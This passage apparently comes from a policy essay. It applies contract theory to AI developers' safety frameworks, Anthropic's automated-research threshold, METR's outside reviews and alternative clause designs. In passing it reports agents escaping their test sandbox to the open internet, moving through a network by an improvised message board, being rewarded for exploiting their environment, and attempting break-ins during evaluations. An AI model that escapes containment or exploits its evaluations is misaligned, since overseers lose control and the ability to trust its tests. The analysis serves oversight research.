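The person can value the umbrella and the savings correctly, because a revolution wouldn't affect either. Someone who takes calm in Haiti for granted will count on getting 10 from the investment and choose it. But with a 50% chance of rain and a 5% chance of revolution, the investment is worth only 4.5 on average, less than the umbrella's 5.5. Releasing a model is more like the investment, and withholding it is more like saving, so a developer may value the cautious choice more accurately than the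 risky one.

Economists usually describe uncertainty with a state space, a list of all the ways the world might turn out. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that models of this kind have no room for unawareness. One of their examples comes from Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city rules would stop him putting the driveway where he wanted it. They propose three conditions for being unaware of something like the driveway rule:

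- Hart does not know about the rule, and does not know that he doesn't know.
- He can never know that he is unaware of this particular rule, since he would have to think of it.
- He is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These seem reasonable, but in a standard model they lead to a contradiction:

1. Hart is unaware of the rule, so he is also unaware of his own unawareness.
2. People don't know that they don't know the things they are unaware of. So Hart doesn't know that he doesn't know about his unawareness.
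3. But nobody can ever know that they are unaware of a particular rule. "Hart doesn't know about his unawareness" is therefore true in every state on the list.
4. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state. So Hart does know that he doesn't know about his unawareness, which contradicts step 2.

The trouble arises because the economist uses one list to describe both the world and what Hart has in mind. If Hart has missed something, his list should be shorter.

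Other researchers have found ways to avoid the result. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that allows several people to be unaware of different things. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model but revises the assumption used in step 4. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the three conditions need to hold only in the states that describe real situations, not in those added to represent someone's beliefs. They give a three-state model in which a person is unaware of something without contradiction. They also distinguish failing to attend to a possibility from lacking the concepts to think of it. A safety team that overlooks accidents in automated laboratories has probably failed to attend to the possibility, which a checklist or a good question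 can correct.

Unawareness can therefore be modeled, but not with a table that gives a probability for each known danger. If a developer adds a row for "anything else", someone still has to choose its probability.

### When a new danger joins the list

Suppose a developer believes that if its next model causes a serious incident, the cause will be a cyberattack with probability 0.6 or a biological weapon with probability 0.4. It then realises that an automated laboratory could also cause an accident. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that after such a discovery, the probabilities of the known dangers should all shrink by the same proportion. If the developer gives laboratory accidents a probability of 0.5, cyberattacks fall to 0.3 and biological weapons to 0.2, which keeps the ratio between them at three to two.

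The name comes from reversing ordinary updating. In ordinary updating, a developer that started with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and then ruled out laboratory accidents (the 0.5) would scale the other two back up to 0.6 and 0.4.

The rule doesn't determine what share of the risk to assign to the new danger. If the developer gave it 0.1, the others would become 0.54 and 0.36, still in a ratio of three to two. These figures are shares of the risk, whereas an outcome commitment limits the total. Suppose the two known dangers together came to exactly the limit of one in 100,000, and the discovery doesn't change them. If laboratory accidents make up half of the new total, it is two in 100,000. If they make up a tenth, it is about 1.1 in 100,000. The developer is over its limit in both cases, but it has to halve the risk in the first and cut it by only about a tenth in the second.

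Even keeping the ratio can be a mistake. A developer that learns what AI agents can do in a laboratory also learns something about biological weapons, and should perhaps raise their probability relative to that of cyberattacks. The rule is most convincing when the discovery is irrelevant to the old dangers.

Karni and Vierø (2014) extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. These people can assign a probability to making such a discovery, and a value to a consequence that may not exist. A developer could base the probability on experience. If three of its last twenty models had turned out to pose a danger it hadn't listed, 15% would be a reasonable starting point for the next model. The developer would learn much less from those cases about how bad the next danger might be.

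### Events that no description fits

People can also know exactly how likely an event is and still be unable to write a useful rule about it. *Undescribable Contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) models two cautious people who want to insure each other. One will have an income of 1 if a certain event happens, and the other will have it if the event doesn't. They know the probability, say one half, and a court could recognise the event afterwards. The economists compare the event to hard-core pornography, which the American judge Potter Stewart declined to define, saying "I know it when I see it".

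Each situation in the model has an endless list of features that are present or absent. A contract can mention as many features as the parties like, provided that the number is finite. The paper includes a way to build an event that no such contract can capture. Here are the first eight situations, sorted by their first two features:

| Features present | The event happens in | It does not happen in |
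|---|---|---|
| Neither | Situation 1 | Situation 8 |
| First only | Situation 3 | Situation 6 |
| Second only | Situation 5 | Situation 4 |
| Both | Situation 7 | Situation 2 |

Knowing both features leaves the probability at one half. A third feature would separate these eight situations, but the list of situations never ends, and across the whole list every combination of three features, or even a thousand, is again split evenly. The best contract the two people can write is therefore no better than no contract, although both would gain from insurance.

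Maskin and Tirole could reply that the parties should wait to see whether the event happens, then use a mechanism to make each other reveal whether it did. Al-Najjar and colleagues agree that only such a mechanism could help them. But, as with the colour of the widget, it can work only if the event changes what the parties would choose afterwards. In the insurance example, both people want more money whatever happens. If having more money makes people more willing to take risks, a mechanism could identify the lucky one by offering them both gambles. If it doesn't, their choices won't reveal who was lucky. The irrelevance theorem therefore solves the problem of undescribable events only in some cases.

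An outcome commitment avoids part of the problem by describing the harm rather than its cause. A criterion such as "more than a thousand deaths" is short, and people can apply it after the harm occurs. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model before then, when it can observe only the features of the model and its users. Those features may not distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones.

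The extreme form of the result depends on an unusual kind of probability, in which each situation in the model has probability zero but all of them together have probability one. The ordinary rules forbid this because an endless list of zeros adds up to zero. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that under the ordinary rules, some finite description would match the event as closely as anyone liked. They conclude that modeling events too complex to describe requires the unusual probabilities. In practice, a finite description can still be far too long to use, since twenty features that are each present or absent make more than a million combinations.

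### How hard to look for surprises

Some dangers stay unforeseen because nobody has paid to look for them. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, studies people who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". In his model, a buyer and a seller can sign a contract for a standard design that may turn out to be wrong. Before signing, the buyer can spend money to find out what might be wrong with it.

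Suppose that after a normal amount of thought, the design still has a 50% chance of being wrong. A wrong design costs the buyer 20 unless the seller changes it, and the two split the gain from any change equally. Because the seller expects to profit from mistakes, it charges 5 less for the standard design than for one that both sides know is right.

| Cost of changing the design later | Buyer's gain from finding the flaw early | Joint gain |
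|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 18 | 14 | 18 |

If changing the design later costs nothing, the buyer would still have to pay the seller 10 for the change. Finding the flaw early saves the buyer that 10 but loses the discount of 5, so the buyer gains 5. The two sides together gain nothing, because they could have fixed the flaw later for free, so whatever the buyer spends on the search is wasted. A seller who noticed the flaw would keep quiet about it. If the change costs 18, finding the flaw early saves the buyer 19 and loses the same discount, so the buyer gains 14. The joint gain is 18, and the seller receives the other 4, so the buyer searches too little.

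An AI developer and its insurer could waste money in the same way by each paying lawyers to hunt for obscure exclusions that only determine who pays for an accident. But a developer is more likely to search too little for dangers to the public. Suppose a $50 million search has a 10% chance of finding a danger that would otherwise cost the public $2 billion and the developer $200 million. The search would save $220 million on average, but only $20 million of that would go to the developer, so a developer that considers only its own losses wouldn't pay for the search.

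Tirole also finds that people tend to look for problems that would hurt them. A developer may therefore search hard for ways its models could be stolen or embarrass it, and less hard for slow damage to people who aren't its customers. Outsiders could help, but in Tirole's model nobody can charge for finding a flaw, because describing it gives the idea away. A researcher who thinks of a new way AI could cause disaster has the same difficulty. A developer could promise a prize in advance, but an independent judge would have to decide which ideas were new.

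### What a developer can foresee

A developer can foresee the kinds and sizes of harm fairly well. Disasters may have countless causes, but most of the harms people fear are deaths, injuries, destroyed property and the loss of control over important systems. Past disasters also give a rough idea of scale. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, so a developer doesn't need to identify the next pathogen to know that a pandemic could kill that many.

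Developers have foreseen some routes to harm in outline, as OpenAI did when it warned that models might bypass their test environments. They have been much less able to foresee what form an incident would take or when it would happen, and they have the least evidence for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. A commitment can therefore define the harms it covers with some confidence, but applying a limit such as a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe requires an estimate that developers have little basis for making.

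Good forecasts could show this is too pessimistic. Before each release, a developer could publish its estimate of the chance that the model will cause a serious incident outside its threat models within a year. If about one in ten of its 10% forecasts came true over dozens of releases, people would have reason to trust its estimates for incidents of that size. The developer would still need evidence that small incidents predict large ones. For example, the ratio of the number of incidents costing $1 million to the number costing $10 million might stay steady as models improved.

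A developer could test how well it foresees routes to harm by giving an outsider a sealed list of the routes it expects before each release. If the lists covered most incidents in enough detail for staff to have built a safeguard, developers would be better at foreseeing routes than they have shown so far. If incidents did serious damage that no framework's definition of harm counted, even the claim that developers can foresee kinds of harm would look too optimistic.

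Kreps's approach offers another test. *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) compares the options people keep with the choices they later make, and shows how to tell when they have completely overlooked some possibilities. A diner who saw no value in having fish on the menu, and then wants fish at dinner, had overlooked the possibility of wanting it. A developer that gives up the power to withdraw a model because it sees no use for it, and later tries to withdraw the model, has probably overlooked a possibility too.

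## Can the level of danger be established honestly?

A developer that promises to keep risk below a limit needs someone to report when a model exceeds it. The people best placed to notice usually work for the developer, which has the most to lose from the news. Maskin's challenge mechanism deals with a similar conflict of interest by fining a buyer who understates what a good is worth. But in Maskin's example the buyer and seller both know the value and only the court doesn't, whereas an AI company knows more about its models than anyone outside it.

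### When one side knows more

Maskin and Tirole suspected that their irrelevance theorem would still hold if one party knew more than the other. But Kunimoto (2008), in *Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage*, showed that being unable to describe future events can matter if one party knows more both when the parties sign the contract and when they later trade. The theorem still holds if the parties know the same things when they sign, even if one of them learns more afterwards.

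Suppose a developer and a regulator agree on a risk limit before the developer trains the model it will apply to. The developer will later know more about the model, but at signing neither side knows whether a strict limit will be expensive. But if the developer has already run early tests, it knows which wording would suit the results, and the regulator can't tell whether the developer wants a change to make the text clearer or easier to satisfy.

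Safety frameworks are usually in this less favourable position, because developers revise them while they have unreleased models in hand. A developer could reduce the problem by applying each new definition only to models it has not begun to train, but a flawed old definition would then still cover the other models for a while.

### What a slight doubt can do

In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012), Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Holden and colleagues found a further weakness in these mechanisms. The mechanisms work when both sides know the facts and each knows that the other knows them, but a very small doubt can stop them working.

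The earlier example shows why. A buyer who values a good at 100 is tempted to announce 80, and the threat of a challenge is supposed to prevent this. Suppose the buyer knows the value exactly, but the seller's information is wrong once in a thousand times:

1. Assume that buyers always tell the truth.
2. A seller whose information points to 100 hears the buyer announce 80. Since buyers are honest, the seller concludes that this is the one time in a thousand.
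3. A buyer who really values the good at 80 would refuse to trade at 90, and the failed challenge would leave the seller with −50 instead of 10. The seller therefore doesn't challenge.
4. A buyer who values the good at 100 can now announce 80 without any risk, so buyers have no reason to tell the truth.

Aghion and colleagues proved that such doubts, however small, stop the best-known mechanism of this type from producing even approximate honesty. They also proved that, for a wide class of goals, any mechanism played in stages can lead to a bad result under some tiny doubt. They suggest that it can help to give a party a good alternative to the deal, as owning an asset does, which makes control relevant again.

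An outside evaluator can easily end up in the seller's position. Suppose test results look alarming, and a developer with an honest record says the test was faulty. A better reputation makes it more reasonable for the evaluator to accept that explanation, but it also means the developer could get away with more if it ever decided to mislead.

### Truth-telling in the laboratory

Aghion, Ernst Fehr, Holden and colleagues (2018) tested a mechanism of this kind on people in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. Participants traded a good in pairs. The buyer announced its value, and the seller could challenge the announcement. In one version both knew the value exactly, and in the other they were slightly uncertain about it.

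A substantial number of buyers lied even when both sides knew the value. Many of the liars doubted that sellers would respond rationally and believed that lying would earn them more. When the value was slightly uncertain, buyers lied more often and kept lying for longer.

In the earlier example, a buyer who expects fewer than about 22% of sellers to challenge a lie does better on average by lying. An honest buyer gets 30, while a liar gets 50 if the seller doesn't challenge and −40 if the seller does.

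In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Michael Powell and Wilkening (2021) found a reason why sellers might not challenge lies. Buyers who were fined heavily for lying often took revenge. In the earlier example, refusing the trade costs a buyer caught lying only 10 (−50 instead of −40), but it takes the seller from 100 to −50. If more than 60% of these buyers would refuse, sellers are better off letting lies pass.

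Sellers in the experiments did become reluctant to challenge buyers, which gave buyers less reason to be honest. In an early version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), most participants who could opt out of the mechanism did. The first redesigns fixed some problems but created others. By 2021 the three economists had a new mechanism that accounted for people's desire for revenge, and participants using it told the truth at high rates.

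In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), Yi-Chun Chen, Holden, Takashi Kunimoto and colleagues tested another design, in which both sides reported at the same time. Participants mostly told the truth, even when they were slightly unsure of the value. So the early failures show that raising the fines can make people less honest, but they don't show that every mechanism will fail.

### What sixteen members of staff thought

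AI developers have not tried anything like these mechanisms. When they report how dangerous a model is, they mostly rely on tests and their staff's judgement. The best-documented case is Anthropic's attempt to decide whether its models can automate AI research.

Anthropic's earlier threshold was the ability to do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on whether the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible precaution, because the company no longer had to be sure about the threshold before examining the danger.

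METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how subjective the judgement was. The models had passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

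Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and called this a significant issue. Anthropic was expected to correct the statement.

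METR also objected that following up only with employees who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Based on its earlier research, METR doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. It also thought Anthropic was asking about the wrong event, because AI could greatly speed up research by running all the experiments while humans still chose the direction.

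METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A company can honestly reach a correct conclusion and still give outsiders too little reason to believe it.

The review was also slow compared with the technology. METR began on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May (METR, 2026). In between, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

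### How much counts as a doubling

By then Anthropic had replaced the threshold with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0, from February, could also be read as meaning a doubling of researchers' productivity, but version 3.1 ruled out that reading.

The two readings are very far apart, as an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) helps show. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and better methods make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold in that year, methods have to become 27 times as effective, which would normally take three years.

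Researchers would have to speed up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. In that model, tripling the pace of new methods without more computing power takes nine times as much labour. A reader who took the February text to be about productivity would have expected researchers to cross the threshold when they became twice as productive, but on the reading Anthropic chose, they might have to become about nine times as productive.

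The July version, 3.4, offers two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
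- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

Each condition closes a loophole or removes a false alarm, but each also requires another judgement. Applying the first means estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which no test of a model can measure. Anthropic's admission that the threshold was hard to put into practice seems fair. Its staff could be honest and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

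### Just under two

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's rate of progress. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures.

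The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader could not have known whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3, and would have felt safer than someone who had read the private report. A rule against false statements does little to prevent true statements that omit how close the company is to the threshold.

When a company revises a safety threshold, it matters who knows how close the company is to crossing it. Anthropic revised its threshold on 8 July, one week before the date by which METR thinks the company may already have crossed it. Anthropic says it did so because of questions raised in discussion, and that may be the whole explanation. Outsiders had no way of knowing at the time how close the company was.

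METR then looked much more closely. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the company's progress since October 2025 with its earlier pace:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
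|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Even with extensive access, METR could not tell whether the figure was above or below two. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thought the threshold had already been crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved had leaned the other way about the position in July.

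Readers can't easily settle the disagreement for themselves. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a respectable reason, because publishing the evidence could have made the danger worse. But the redactions mean that people outside have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

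Anthropic's own position also changed quickly between 26 October and 10 November. Zinner traced it through the company's prospectus for selling shares and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
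| 9 November | It did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had determined that the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Counting expectations also makes sense, since the research behind faster progress is finished by the time that progress shows up in benchmarks. But outsiders find it harder to check a forecast than a measurement, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the evidence METR could not publish.

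### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to give outsiders something to check. For each threat model, the company must present its evidence about what its models can do and how they behave, and describe its safeguards, how well they work, and the risk that remains. It must also say whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and whether its decisions to start using new models internally since the previous report still seem reasonable.

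Anthropic can leave sensitive material out of the public version of the report. It must commission a full outside review if the omissions are important and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. The rule did not require any of METR's reviews up to early November, because Anthropic had not yet reached that conclusion about any model.

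The determination of 10 November makes the rule harder to apply. Anthropic has concluded that the threshold is met, but it based this on models that don't exist yet, and it doubts that its newest released model qualifies. Read literally, the rule might not apply to Anthropic's next report, because no model in it would be highly capable. That reading is strained, because the policy says the threshold is intended to reflect the definition of a highly capable model, and outside review is among the steps Anthropic plans to take once the threshold is met. The company could remove the doubt by changing the rule to cover every report it publishes after that point.

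### Who can challenge a developer

METR's work is the nearest thing Anthropic has to the challenge in Maskin's mechanism, but the incentives are very different:

| | Maskin's mechanism | METR's work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can challenge | The other party to the contract | An evaluator the company has invited |
| What the challenger knows | The same facts as the other party | Whatever the company shares |
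| What exposes a false claim | The buyer agrees to pay more than the announced value | The evaluator's judgement |
| Result of a sound challenge | The challenger gains 90 | No payment, but perhaps a better reputation |
| Result of an unsound challenge | The challenger pays a fine and loses the sale | A worse reputation, and perhaps less access |
| Cost of making a false claim | A fine | Bad publicity, if the evaluator can publish |

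Anthropic has improved its access terms for outside reviewers. For a pilot review in 2025, it gave METR an unredacted report, a draft of its internal criticism of that report and some of the underlying data (METR 2025). METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it had ten business days to test the model and otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic told it (METR 2026). Anthropic could also edit METR's summary.

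As late as October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. That month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. A team inside the company is harder to mislead than one that only receives a document, because it can ask for the data behind a claim and notice what the document leaves out.

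METR still works at Anthropic at the company's invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, in a relationship with, or living with one of its employees, but it doesn't bar friends of employees.

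Gyges is right about authority. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be candid is weaker, because METR has publicly said that one of Anthropic's risk assessments rested on inadequate evidence and that another understated how close the company was to its threshold.

The laboratory results raise a separate worry about retaliation. Buyers in the experiments were willing to pay a little to hurt a seller who had rightly challenged them, and sellers held back from challenging when they expected this. Anthropic could end METR's access with little harm to itself, while METR would lose months of work and its best source of evidence. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has threatened this, but the possibility alone could make an evaluator more cautious. A developer could give evaluators access for a fixed term, such as two years, and let someone else decide whether to end it early.

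A company also needs to lose something if its claims are misleading. Investors can sue an American company over misleading statements in its prospectus, and Anthropic published its determination about the threshold in its prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. One case can't show that legal liability made the company more forthcoming, and a prospectus is written for people who might lose money, not for everyone who might be harmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the redacted evidence without the company's permission, and the company would face legal penalties for lying to them.

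None of this helps when the developer doesn't know the truth either. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Bigger penalties for lying would not have revealed the gap sooner, but an outsider who tested the filters every month might have found it.

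Anthropic and METR could also borrow the idea of simultaneous reports. Before each Risk Report, each could send the Trust an estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, without seeing the other's. If Anthropic wrote 1.5 and METR wrote 2, the Trust would know to ask why before the report came out. If the more worrying figure applied until they agreed, an evaluator that loses nothing by exaggerating might do so routinely, so the Trust would also need to keep a record of whose estimates turned out to be more accurate.

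## Four kinds of clause tried on the same surprises

An honest report of a danger changes little unless the developer has promised to act on it, and the promise may not cover a danger its drafters did not expect. We can compare the four answers by writing a clause for each and asking what it would have required Anthropic or OpenAI to do in the five episodes between 2023 and 2026.

### Five short clauses

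The baseline is a listed-danger clause of the usual kind, applied to each company's own list as it stood at the time:

> The developer will not release a model that crosses a threshold in this framework until it has the safeguards listed for that threshold.

A developer that commits to outcomes might promise this:

> The developer will not train, test, use or release a model unless it can show that the yearly chance of the model causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, by any route, is below one in 10,000.

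A developer that wants to settle who decides could write:

> A panel that the company does not appoint will decide any question this framework leaves open. No change that loosens the framework will take effect without the panel's consent.

A fixed prohibition with a cautious default might read:

> Staff will stop any run in which a model leaves its test environment. If a model shows a significant ability that the developer did not predict and cannot explain, the developer will not release the model or widen its use until an independent reviewer accepts a written case for doing so.

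And a developer that states a purpose and lets the text change could say:

> The developer will keep the risk of catastrophe from its models as low as it reasonably can. Within 60 days of finding a new danger, it will revise this framework or publish its reasons for not revising it.

Anyone drafting clauses in December 2026 knows how the episodes turned out, and that hindsight makes the sentence about test environments in particular look better. But a drafter could have written that sentence in April 2025, because OpenAI's examples of safeguards against a misaligned model already included sandboxing and limited internet access.

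### What each clause would have required

| Episode | Listed dangers | Outcome limit | Outside panel | Prohibition and default | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's cyber abilities | Nothing | A safety argument covering cyberattacks | A ruling on release | A hold, if Anthropic had not predicted the abilities | Reasonable care, then a new rule or reasons |
| Astra at the Critical level | No release until OpenAI had written the safeguards | A safety argument for development and release | A ruling on what counted as a halt | A hold, if OpenAI had not predicted the abilities | A Critical standard or reasons by 6 October |
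| Hugging Face | Nothing, because a test is not a release | A safety argument for the test itself | A ruling, if someone asked for one | A stop once a model left its test environment | New testing rules or reasons |
| Anthropic's autonomy threshold | Safeguards that Anthropic later thought unnecessary | Nothing, if Anthropic could show the risk was low | Consent to relax the rule | Nothing, if Anthropic had predicted the ability | Reasons for relaxing the rule |
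| Rivals and governments | No release without the safeguards, whatever rivals did | No release above the limit, whatever rivals did | Consent to drop the promise to pause | Nothing | Reasons for dropping the promise |

The prohibition would have made the most difference in the Hugging Face case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, weeks before the breach. The prohibition would have required staff to stop the run then, without first judging how dangerous it was. Investigating at that point might also have revealed that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, which OpenAI found only later.

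A panel would have helped only if someone had asked it beforehand whether to run the test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has the final say on whether the framework covers an ambiguous case. But in July OpenAI planned to take the incident to the group after completing its own review, long after the test had been run.

It is debatable whether the cautious default would have applied to Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic described gains above its previous trend, but it had seen signs of them during training and had an explanation it found satisfactory. Only a prediction recorded before training could have shown whether the abilities were a surprise. Anthropic also disclosed that, late in its testing, it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, and an alarm that relies on test results will not go off for an ability the tests fail to detect.

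OpenAI's framework has a similar trigger, which covers minor model updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But the trigger only requires tests in the three tracked categories, so a surprising ability outside them could pass through the process without anyone having to stop.

For Astra, the outcome limit would have required the fullest argument, and OpenAI had some of the evidence. It built tests that tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of solving their task. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did. But getting from that result to a yearly chance of one in 10,000 would have taken a lot of guesswork. The purpose clause would have come too late, because its 60-day period would have ended more than a month after Astra's release.

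None of the clauses deals well with rivals. The listed-danger clause and the outcome limit would have held Anthropic to a pause that it thought could backfire, while the purpose clause would have let it go ahead after publishing an explanation. The cautious default covers only surprises that come from a model. A panel could at least have weighed Anthropic's argument, but it would have known no more than the company about rivals' plans. Anthropic now promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every rival with a similarly capable model can make a strong argument for safety. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a promise applies.

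### A danger that a pause cannot remove

A surprise from December 2026 exposes a gap in all five clauses. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on. The weaknesses have existed since the methods were created. They do not affect the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

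A warning had come in July, when Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Holding back the models would not have made the cryptography stronger, and another laboratory's model could find the same weaknesses. People are safer only if those who run important systems hear about the problem and replace the cryptography in time. None of the five clauses would have required the two companies to warn anybody, but they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

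Three days after the statement, Anthropic banned customers from using its Claude models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expected its new filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model but warned that they might block some legitimate research in number theory (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, 2026). Supporters of a living text hope for quick revisions like this one. However, the ban applies to customers and doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular treatment of its unreleased models.

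### Twenty invented releases

The episodes show which clauses would have applied, but there are too few of them to show how the costs compare, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer makes 20 release decisions. Two of the models have a hidden danger that is not on the developer's list, and each danger will cost 100 if the developer releases the model. A pause costs 8 and gives the developer time to find and remove the danger. An alarm for unexplained abilities goes off for five models, only one of which is dangerous. The other dangerous model behaves just as the developer predicted.

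| Clause | Total loss | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Listed dangers only | 200 | Both dangers get through |
| Pause on every alarm | 140 | Five pauses cost 40, and one danger gets through |
| A decider rules on each alarm | 208 − 92*q* | The decider stops the flagged danger with probability *q* and orders one needless pause |
| Outcome commitment | 216 − 184*r* | The developer detects each danger with probability *r* and makes two needless pauses |
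| Text amended after the first harm | 108 or 200 | The new rule stops the other danger only if it is of the same kind |

The decider does better than the automatic pause only if *q* is above about 0.74. With a decider who is right 70% of the time, the developer would lose more than by pausing on every alarm. The decider avoids a loss of 24 from three needless pauses, but a 30% chance of letting through a loss of 100 outweighs that.

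Nobody knows what *q* is at a real developer. After the alert at OpenAI on 27 June, people made the wrong decision. Axios reported that staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and still let the evaluation continue. The staff knew what was happening, so a better alarm would not have helped much. One mistake is compatible with a high *q*, but it gives no reason to assume that *q* is above 0.74.

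The outcome commitment needs a detection rate of only about 0.41 to beat the automatic pause, because the developer might catch both dangers, not just the one that sets off the alarm. But nobody has listed these dangers, and a developer that estimates risk only for the dangers it knows about will have a detection rate *r* close to zero. In its document for regulators, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. An outcome commitment based on those estimates would work much like a list.

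An amended text has the lowest loss, 108, if the two dangers are alike, but does no better than the list if they aren't. A developer can't know in advance whether they will be alike.

### If pauses become more expensive

The ranking depends heavily on what a pause costs. Suppose *q* is 0.6, *r* is 0.4, and there is an even chance that the two dangers are of the same kind. The average losses are then:

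| Clause | Pause costs 2 | Pause costs 8 | Pause costs 20 | Pause costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed dangers only | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Pause on every alarm | 110 | 140 | 200 | 300 |
| A decider rules on each alarm | 143 | 153 | 172 | 204 |
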